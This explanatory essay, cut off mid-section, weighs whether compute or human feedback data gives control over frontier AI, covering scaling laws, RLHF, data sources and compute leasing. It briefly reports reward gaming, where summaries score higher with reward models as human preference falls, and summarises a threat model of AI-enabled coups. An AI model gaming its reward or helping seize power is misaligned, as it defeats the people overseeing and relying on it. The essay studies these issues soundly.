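# Whether compute or human feedback data determines who controls frontier AI capability

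## What the question asks

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and a small number of companies make them. Each one requires very large amounts of compute and data. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run a model, measured in arithmetic operations or chips. Data is the material a model learns from, and much of it records what people wrote, judged or did. Since about 2017, researchers, companies and governments have argued over which of the two gives control of the technology. Some expect control to go to whoever has the hardware, because more compute has tended to produce more capable models. Others point out that developers rely on human judgement to make a model useful, and expect that reliance to give far more people a say.

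*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the classic statement of the hardware view. It lists data, algorithms and compute as the technical ingredients of AI, which skilled people combine, and describes compute as an especially good point for governments to intervene. Chips are physical objects, so an owner can refuse access to them, whereas datasets, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Two companies can train on Wikipedia at the same time, but they cannot both use the full capacity of one chip at once.

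### How a model is made

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the process of adjusting them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage of text, and the training program slightly adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely next time. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The resulting model has learned a great deal about the world but is not yet a dependable assistant.

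Post-training changes how the model behaves and adds to what it can do. Developers train the model on example answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards its successful attempts at a task. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the reward comes from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from an automatic check, such as a known answer to a mathematics problem or a software test. Bengio and colleagues describe post-training as needing a moderate amount of compute and a lot of labour, although synthetic data, which models or simulations generate, is reducing the labour needed.

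Running a trained model also takes compute. One answer takes almost none compared with a training run, but people request a great many answers. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that use already took most of the world's AI compute. Developers have since found that models solve harder problems if they work through longer chains of reasoning before answering, which increases the compute needed for each answer. A company can therefore own a finished model and still lack the chips to serve everyone who wants to use it.

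The leading companies publish little about how they train their models, so the clearest worked example comes from a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which released six models along with their data and code. The team's report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), describes a largest model with 375 billion parameters. Pretraining on 15.1 trillion tokens took most of the compute. The model was then trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, with longer documents and more reasoning. Post-training took 13.3 days. For 4.7 of those days, the model practised in simulated workplaces with a search engine or a simulated user, while an automatic verifier scored the results. The other 8.6 days were spent training on demonstrations, which totalled about 330 billion tokens, or roughly 2% of the tokens used before post-training.

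Those are one team's proportions, and a company that spends heavily on specialists may divide its effort quite differently. But they show why the two camps argue about different stages of training. The chips go mainly to pretraining, while a developer makes choices about behaviour mostly in the short stage at the end.

### Four kinds of human data

Developers who sell general-purpose models in the European Union must publish a summary of what they trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum that every summary must include. Two of these summaries, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, give a fair picture of the human data behind frontier models.

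The most obvious kind of data is text that people wrote for some other purpose, such as court rulings or software documentation. The K2 team lists Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, patents, case law, the proceedings of the European Parliament and several crawls of the open web among its sources. Authors and publishers may own the rights to such text without controlling who has copies of it. OpenAI and Anthropic both draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and both run their own crawlers. OpenAI dates its crawled material from roughly March 2013 to May 2026. A website can post an instruction telling these crawlers to stay away, and both companies say their crawlers respect it, in Anthropic's case "where appropriate". Publishers whose archives never went online have more bargaining power, and OpenAI mentions partnerships that may include access to such archives.

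Preference comparisons are a much smaller dataset, and they are collected more deliberately. A worker reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes recruiting such workers through data work platforms to select preferences and to try to provoke bad behaviour. The developer that orders the comparisons usually holds them.

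Expert-made data costs more per item. Specialists write example answers, realistic tasks and the rules for grading them. OpenAI reports that it worked with experienced professionals to create data representing real knowledge work, and that both its own staff and outside vendors produce data of this kind. The contract determines who holds the data, which may be the developer or a vendor who can sell similar material to a competitor.

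The last kind of data is records of use, such as conversations, coding sessions, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The company that runs the product holds these records, so a newcomer without users has none. OpenAI may train on what people do in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. Anthropic may use a conversation if the user sends feedback about it or has chosen to allow training, and it may also use data from its employees' work with unreleased models.

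Human feedback data, in the strict sense, is only the data that people produce about a model's behaviour. It includes preference comparisons and the ratings and corrections within records of use, but not a court ruling, however useful that is for pretraining. Arguments that "AI depends on people" often conflate feedback with other human-produced data, although the people involved, and what they could do about that dependence, are quite different.

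Neither company discloses how much of each kind of data it uses. For text, both chose the highest option on the form, "more than 10 trillion" tokens. Volume would be a poor guide to importance anyway, since a few thousand well-made tasks might improve a model's legal work more than another billion web pages would.

### Who owns a chip, who rents it and who decides what runs on it

Control of compute is also ambiguous, since it could mean owning the compute or using it. The research group Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the compute they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Most of these suppliers are hyperscalers, the few companies with very large fleets of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's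 AI compute at the end of 2025.

Even in Google's case, knowing who owns the chips is not enough to know who uses them. Epoch AI explains that Google divides its chips among its laboratory Google DeepMind, the rest of its business, and cloud customers. Those customers include Anthropic, a direct competitor. Ownership and use differ enough that Epoch AI began tracking use separately in September 2026, with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

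More than one company can have a say over the same machines, as a data centre in Memphis shows. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent more than 300 megawatts of capacity at Colossus 1, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceX, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Anthropic decides from day to day whether the chips train a new model or answer customers. However, Musk wrote that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", a condition that Fortune (2026) could not find in the formal press release. He later said the lease ran for 180 days, after which either side could cancel at 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Earlier reports had described a three-year arrangement. Musk added that SpaceX might need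 the capacity back if compute became very tight.

A government that neither owns nor rents chips can still overrule the companies that do on which models customers can use. On 12 June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer in order to comply, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The shutdown was temporary, and by September the company was releasing a successor, Fable 5.1, for general use.

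### Building, shaping and withholding

Control over AI can mean at least three different abilities. Building means making a frontier model, much as someone with money, a kitchen and a cook can open a restaurant. Shaping means influencing how the model behaves. Regular customers do this to a restaurant when they send back the soup until the recipe changes, though they couldn't have opened the restaurant themselves. Withholding means denying the builder something it needs, as a landlord can close the restaurant by ending the lease, without trying to influence the menu.

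"Compute decides" and "feedback decides" can both be true, because compute might determine who can build a frontier model while human feedback determines much of how the model answers. A worker who compares answers for Anthropic doesn't gain the ability to train a rival to Claude, and SpaceX doesn't gain a say in how Claude answers by renting out a data center. Evidence for one claim is therefore not automatically evidence against the other, though much of the dispute consists of treating it that way.

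Building and shaping overlap somewhat. Building a model takes text as well as chips, so people who own text may have some control over the process, and shaping a model takes chips as well as human judgements. If Musk ever enforced his condition about harming humanity, a hardware owner would be using the power to withhold hardware to shape a model.

It is also unclear whether the people who supply feedback are the ones shaping the model. Their choices change it, but the company picks the questions and decides whether to use the answers. Anthropic says its post-training aims to produce an assistant that behaves according to the values in "Claude's constitution", a document the company publishes. Workers whose judgements help a model follow a document they didn't write have some influence, but much less than if they could vote on what the document says.

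### The withdrawal test

Chips and human judgements have no common unit, so it is hard to say whose supplier has more power over a model. One way to compare them is to imagine that a group withdrew its input, then ask what frontier models would lose and how long it would take to replace. The group has strong control if the loss would be large and the replacement slow. If developers could replace the input within days, its control is weak, however much they use the input today.

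Anthropic presented its Colossus 1 deal with SpaceX as a way to raise customers' usage limits, so if SpaceX suddenly withdrew, the first effect would probably be tighter limits for customers. Anthropic would keep its trained models and its other suppliers, but replacing 300 megawatts could take much longer than 90 days in a tight market. SpaceX therefore has some leverage over Anthropic, but it is limited. If Amazon and Google withdrew together, the harm would be far greater, because they supply most of the compute Anthropic uses.

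A website that turns crawlers away tomorrow is in a weaker position, because it can deny developers only its future pages. Copies of most old pages will remain in Common Crawl and in the developers' own collections. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with chips, which a renter can no longer use once the owner takes them back. Developers do lose material that has to be up to date, such as news, new software and current slang.

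Substitutes for human data matter just as much, and it is easy to underestimate how much they depend on human writing. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 team's pretraining data are synthetic, but the team based part of that material on documents from an index of 994 million web pages, and the language models that generated the synthetic text had learned from human text. The result shows that developers can produce much more training data from the human text they have, but it doesn't show whether they could start without any.

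Control also depends on whether a group can act together. If every ChatGPT user opted out of training on the same day, OpenAI would lose a large supply of feedback, but nobody is in a position to organise that. The same goes for preference workers, whom a developer can replace one at a time. A hyperscaler's management, by contrast, can refuse a customer after a single meeting. The test therefore has to consider whether somebody could organise a withdrawal, as well as whether it would do damage.

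### Why people treat this as a catastrophic risk

People worry that control of frontier AI will become too concentrated, but also that it will spread too widely. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that one person or a very small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy, because AI systems loyal to a leader could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup has always needed. It considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects the most likely plotters. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that one developer might gain a huge lead if AI takes over the work of improving AI. The other worry is that dangerous abilities will spread too widely for anyone to restrain. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or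 biological weapon, though it could not replace the rare expertise needed for a new one. Anthropic keeps extra safeguards on the public version and gives only vetted users direct access to the less restricted one, which it can do only while it holds the weights. Nobody could do the same for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Letting more people build frontier models would therefore ease the fear of a coup but worsen the fear of a home-made weapon. The weapons danger is smaller if more people only influence how the models behave, since they can do that without having a copy.

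## 2018 to 2024: the argument that capability follows compute

The hardware view began in 2018, when OpenAI estimated how much compute had gone into well-known AI results and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", puts the total growth at 300,000-fold. That range runs from AlexNet, an image classifier trained on two graphics cards in less than a week, to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself.

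Before 2012, the compute behind leading results doubled about every two years, roughly the pace at which chips improve under Moore's law. Specialised chips account for part of the acceleration after 2012, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to run more chips at once and employers being willing to pay for them. This matters for control because a university on a steady budget can keep up if the compute needed for leading results grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, but not if it grows tenfold every year.

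OpenAI named compute, data and algorithms as the three drivers of progress, and measured compute because it was by far the easiest to count. It also listed important results that had needed very little compute. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, introduced in a 2017 paper. Training it took about a nine-hundredth of the compute OpenAI estimated for a large translation system.

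Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first and then stops helping, while general methods that can use more computation keep improving. In chess, a program using massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go, speech recognition and computer vision followed much the same pattern.

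Sutton was advising researchers on how to spend their time, not predicting who would control AI. His argument relies on computing getting cheaper for everybody, which by itself would let more people build AI. It implies concentrated control only when combined with OpenAI's finding that leading developers' use of compute was growing much faster than its price was falling.

### The scaling laws

Neither essay gave developers a way to predict how much a larger budget would improve a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) tried to provide one in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and recorded each one's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

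The results followed smooth curves over a very wide range. With enough text, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and the shape of the network made little difference. Kaplan and colleagues also gave a simple rule for the cost of training:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter.

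"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended using most of any additional compute to train larger models. It estimated that the amount of training text should grow only as compute to the power 0.27, so a millionfold increase in compute would call for about 42 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion, on only about 300 billion tokens each.

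This turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of the same training schedule for every model, which distorted readings from partway through a run. Most of the earlier models had also been much smaller. Their own results fit this formula:

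L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and tokens, as before. E is the loss that even a perfect model with unlimited text would have, since it still couldn't predict every next word. A/N^α is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

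DeepMind's published constants were slightly off because the fitting program had stopped too early. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and got E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at the best split, whereas the new ones imply about 20, in line with DeepMind's other two methods. The new value of B is still quite uncertain, so small differences in the figures below are illustrative.

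### What a tenfold budget buys

DeepMind tested its conclusion by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the rule above, training took 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion operations, or about 5.9 × 10^23. The table applies the corrected constants to both models and to some larger budgets.

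| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's budget, split evenly | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| Ten times the budget, all spent on size | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
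| A hundred times the budget, split evenly | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Gopher lost far more from having too little text than from having too few parameters. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can add parameters only by training on fewer tokens. The best split between parameters (N) and tokens (D) is where α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. The two sides are 0.018 and 0.048 for Gopher, while both are about 0.028 for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant as budgets grow because the exponents α and β are nearly equal.

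Increasing the budget tenfold removes about a third of the avoidable loss, meaning the part above E, and raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.9% to 14.6%. The predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla is only half the size of this improvement, yet Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. Professional forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

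The formula partly supports the hardware view, since a developer can expect a better model from a larger budget before spending any of it. This makes a very large investment much easier to justify. However, returns diminish steadily, so a rival with a tenth of the budget should end up with a model that is worse but not hopeless.

### From capability to power

*Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) was early in moving from the claim that compute makes models better to the claim that whoever has compute has power. Policy papers of the time treated compute only as a precondition for recent breakthroughs. A 2016 White House report, for example, mentioned it in passing as one of three causes. Hwang argued that hardware also influences how AI affects the economy and society.

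If Hwang was right, organisations without much compute should have lost ground once AI began to need it. Ahmed and Wahed (2020) tested this in *The De-democratization of AI*, using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They treated AlexNet's unexpected success in 2012 as a shock to AI research, and used conferences in other parts of computer science to estimate what would have happened without it. Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than estimated, universities ranked in the world's top 50 published 40 more, and those ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer.

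This is good evidence of concentration but weaker evidence that compute caused it. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the divergence only partly to compute, based on the wording of the papers. They also note that the same firms had large private datasets and could afford to hire professors away from universities. Either advantage could have produced much of the same pattern.

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) started with 650 notable models and selected those in the top quarter for compute among their contemporaries. Universities made about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams entirely from industry made 81% in 2022. The researchers excluded models that were notable only for being widely used, because including them would have favored companies, which have customers that universities mostly lack.

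The compute gap between universities and companies was widest for language and image models. The largest such model from an academic-led team ran on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, and still used less than 1% of the compute of the largest industry model. Many academics turned to studying models that companies had released, such as Google's BERT, which lets companies decide what academics can examine. Compute was not the only constraint, because universities also lacked engineers who could run thousands of chips together. But Chinese research organisations, some with generous government funding for compute, made a notable share of the large models from outside industry. This suggests that a lack of resources held universities elsewhere back more than anything inherent to universities did.

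In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, took the argument beyond research, writing that access to compute affects who can build AI, what kind they build and who profits. A start-up that wanted to train a model usually needed credits or some other arrangement with a cloud company, and those companies often sold AI themselves. OpenAI had adopted a for-profit structure, and then taken Microsoft's money, largely because it needed compute.

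AI Now argued that companies that have already paid for data centres benefit if AI continues to need them, so they have reason to fund and promote research that relies on them. It cited the researcher Sara Hooker's concept of a "hardware lottery", in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available machines. Compute may therefore look decisive partly because its owners have paid for most of the research into whether it is. The scaling laws show that compute improves one family of models, but not what researchers would have found with the same money and different incentives.

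### Why chips are easier to control than text

Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing compute on four of its properties. The table compares compute, public text and private data on these properties. Private data, such as usage records and expert-made tasks, is rather different from public text.

| Property | Compute | Public text | Private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable: an outsider can notice it | Large training runs need thousands of chips in a large data centre with a heavy power supply | A copy sits on ordinary storage | The holder has no need to reveal it |
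| Excludable: an owner can keep others from using it | The owner can refuse access to the machine | Anyone with a copy can make another | The holder can refuse access until a copy gets out |
| Quantifiable: someone can measure and check it | Inspectors can count chips and operations | Inspectors can count tokens but not their usefulness | Volume says little about quality |
| Concentrated in supply: few producers exist | A few firms dominate chip design, manufacturing and the machines behind them | Millions of people write it | One company holds each product's records, but many people can write expert tasks |

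Concentration makes the other properties of compute much more useful to a government, because the government can act on a handful of companies instead of every buyer. According to the AI Now Institute, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the equipment needed to produce the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan is the dominant manufacturer. In 2023 ASML needed the Dutch government's approval to repair certain machines it had already sold to China, so the government could weaken equipment already in a customer's factory by refusing repairs.

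The four properties show that compute is easier to govern than data, not that it contributes more to a model. Sastry and colleagues warn that better algorithms and hardware will weaken controls on compute, and that some dangerous specialised models need little of it. They also worry that control over compute could itself concentrate power. The gap in governability is widest for public text and much narrower for private data, which a company can withhold almost as firmly as a chip for as long as the data stays secret.

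### Text was cheap, not unimportant

DeepMind's formula predicts loss from the number of parameters and training tokens. Compute enters only indirectly, as the processing needed to train that many parameters on that many tokens. More chips therefore help only while a developer has text to train the model on. On the constants above, a model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens could not get below a loss of 1.892, even with unlimited parameters. A finite model with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute budget would reach 1.886 if its developer could find ten times as much text.

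Data looked like a side issue mostly because developers could collect web text for almost nothing, and their competitors could collect the same text. An ingredient that everybody has can be essential without giving anyone an advantage. Chips were expensive and some developers had far more of them, so differences in compute explained who was ahead. If web text had been as expensive as chips, people would probably have described the competition as a race for data.

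The training text also depended on unpaid human judgement. Kaplan and colleagues' classic demonstration of the power of scale used 20.3 million documents from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers kept only links with a score of at least three from other users, as a sign that people had found the page interesting or useful. These votes rated web pages rather than a model's answers, so they aren't human feedback data in the strict sense, but they did help select the training data.

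The formula doesn't capture this contribution because D is the number of tokens, regardless of their quality. Hoffmann and colleagues expected larger datasets to help only if the data was good, and called for more attention to collecting it. By their estimates, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, about 70 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Lower loss also doesn't guarantee a more useful assistant, as results from OpenAI's InstructGPT models showed in 2022.

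Developers soon wanted more text than the formula recommended. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes that Meta reportedly trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount. The constants above give such a model a loss of about 1.930, compared with 1.921 for the evenly split model with a similar budget. But Llama 3 has only a third as many parameters, so each answer costs much less to produce. A company with many users can therefore spend less on chips later by training on more text.

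### Whose knowledge does the computer replace?

Language models are often cited as proof of Sutton's lesson because they improved as developers made them bigger. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), Anna Rogers, who studies natural language processing, doubts that they prove it. She agrees that researchers no longer write grammar rules into their programs. But Sutton's essay was about the knowledge of the people who build a system, and it leaves out the knowledge in the training data. A language model takes in far more human knowledge than any hand-written program did, and that knowledge comes from millions of writers instead of a few researchers.

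The disagreement is largely about whether language resembles chess and Go. A Go program can generate as many games as its owner can afford, and the rules determine who won each one. But people have to write text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Rogers doesn't accept synthetic text as a solution, because the model that generates it learned from people. Sutton himself seems unsure. In a podcast interview that Rogers quotes, he described language models as using massive computation but also as "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and wondered whether systems that learn from experience would replace them.

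I think Rogers is right about the history, but the argument is weaker where a computer can check the answer. Mathematics and programming are a little like Go, since a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that pass. Rogers partly allows for this by limiting the claim to subjects where much of what a model has to learn is human knowledge, not only physics or abstract logic.

OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson’s Bitter Lesson* suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. Even if Sutton is right that babies and animals don't learn by imitation, a system that ignored everything people have written would need an enormous amount of compute to rediscover it. Human text is therefore a substitute for compute. A sufficiently rich developer could in principle use less text and more compute, but almost no developer would want to at today's prices.

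Rogers adds that developers should treat contributors as stakeholders and reward them, because the world keeps changing and rare topics will always need new material. This is a good reason for developers to pay for future work, but it gives little bargaining power to authors whose text developers already have.

### Laws that count operations

By the time Rogers wrote, governments had already put the hardware view into law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 United States executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such rules assume larger pretraining runs are the main source of new capabilities, which was becoming less true. Leading developers had reportedly been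 disappointed by their latest large runs and were getting better results from models that reasoned for longer before answering.

Caputo argued partly that text was running short. One estimate put the world's stock at about 300 trillion tokens, while leading models used about 15 trillion. If model size and training text grow in equal proportion, using twenty times as much text takes 400 times as much compute. At the tenfold annual growth in compute that OpenAI measured in 2018, the stock would have run out in less than three years. Synthetic data has since eased the limit, as the K2 team's 10 trillion synthetic tokens illustrate, so counting only existing text puts the end of scaling too early.

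The criticism of the thresholds holds up better. Splitting 10^25 operations in Chinchilla's proportions would produce a model with about 290 billion parameters, trained on 5.8 trillion tokens. Llama 3 at 70 billion parameters took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations and falls below the European threshold, even though it was trained on more than twice as much text. Longer reasoning also requires chips, so its success doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering, but it does make the size of a training run a less useful guide for regulators to what a model can do. Caputo recommends that regulators also monitor data, algorithmic advances and the compute that models use to answer, although in 2018 OpenAI had found the first two hard to track.

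## 2017 to 2022: human feedback becomes part of training

A model with a low loss predicts text well, but it may not do what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, for example, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments, which might well come next on a web page but don't help the person asking. A version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human judgements wrote the story.

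The method came from research on robots and video games. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the program has done. In a video game, the score can be the reward, but it is hard to write a formula for how well a robot has scrambled an egg, and a program can satisfy a rough formula without doing the task well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead learned the reward from people's judgments. They asked people to compare two attempts because people found it much easier to choose the better one consistently than to score each consistently.

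### How RLHF works

Developers usually start by training a language model on example answers that people wrote, so that the model makes reasonable attempts. Workers then choose between the model's answers to the same request.

The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model. This is usually a language model whose final layer, which would normally predict the next token, now outputs a single score for an answer. The scores predict which answer a person will choose:

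P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. Chess rating systems use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win in much the same way.

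Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the workers' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the worker's choice. If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the loss is 0.31 if the worker chooses A and 1.31 if the worker chooses B. Training adjusts the scores more in the second case.

Finally, the language model practises on new requests. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No worker has to read these answers, so a limited number of judgements can guide a very large number of attempts. The algorithm maximises the score minus a penalty:

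R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

In this formula, x is the request, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. The language model now gives that answer with probability π(y|x), and before reinforcement learning it did so with probability π₀(y|x). The strength of the penalty is β. The penalty is there because the reward model has learned from a narrow range of answers, and its scores become unreliable when the language model's answers fall outside that range.

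OpenAI used a β of 0.02 for the model that wrote the frog story. If training made each of the 200 tokens in an answer 28% more probable, the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's new and old probabilities would be about 50. Multiplying that by β gives a penalty of about 1 point, which would cancel a lead that wins 73% of comparisons.

### Backflips and Reddit posts

In the 2017 experiments, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task and then compared video clips lasting a second or two, taking three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks without giving their program the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more uneven, even with 5,500 comparisons each. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to backflip by making 900 comparisons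 themselves, in less than an hour.

Human labour was already a substantial part of the cost of training on one Atari game, at about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. The timing of the feedback also mattered. When the researchers gathered every comparison at the start in a test with simulated judgements, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong without trying to score, so rallies went on forever. A developer who needs fresh judgements throughout training depends on the people who supply them for longer than one who can buy a finished dataset.

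Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to a harder language task, summarizing Reddit posts, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Contractors, 36 of whom the researchers thanked by name, compared 64,832 pairs of summaries. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times the size that was trained only to imitate the users' summaries.

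Some of the improvement came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered their scores by about five percentage points. The researchers also couldn't afford to collect an equally large set of high-quality example summaries, so the experiment doesn't show whether collecting comparisons was a better use of labour than writing examples.

They did test the two inputs to the reward model separately. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. More compute therefore improved even the part of the system trained only to imitate human judgement. Both data and compute were expensive. The comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work, and reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days.

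The experiment also showed why the penalty is necessary. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened it, summaries first improved and then got worse, although the reward model's scores kept rising. Eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

### InstructGPT and the 1.3-billion-parameter model

OpenAI then applied RLHF to the whole range of requests that customers sent to GPT-3, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for roughly 13,000 prompts and ranked the models' answers to another 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which gives six to 36 comparisons per prompt and roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million in total, before OpenAI dropped the ties. For reinforcement learning, OpenAI used 31,000 customer prompts that needed no human labels.

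The comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3 is the strongest early evidence that human feedback is important. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had about 135 times as many parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt to help it follow instructions.

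Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their choice of test requests or raters explained the preference for InstructGPT. The test requests came from people using earlier versions of InstructGPT, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on requests that customers had written for GPT-3. New raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original raters did.

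The amount of human-made data doesn't explain the result either. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections of academic language tasks, and raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. The academic collections favour tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification, whereas about 57% of customers' requests called for brainstorming or open-ended writing. OpenAI could see this in its customers' requests, so the experiment is also early evidence that usage records are valuable.

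Feedback training used very little compute compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues reported that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. For the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, training on example answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60. Together that is about 1.8% of GPT-3's pretraining compute, not counting the reward model or experiments. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on this kind of training was a better investment than building a larger model.

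The comparison with the small model is less lopsided than it looks, because its reward model had 6 billion parameters. If both models were trained on 300 billion tokens, as the largest GPT-3 was, the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 27 petaflop/s-days to pretrain the small model and 125 for the reward model. The total is still only about 4% of the compute used to train GPT-3, but most of it went into the reward model.

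### What the raters' preference leaves out

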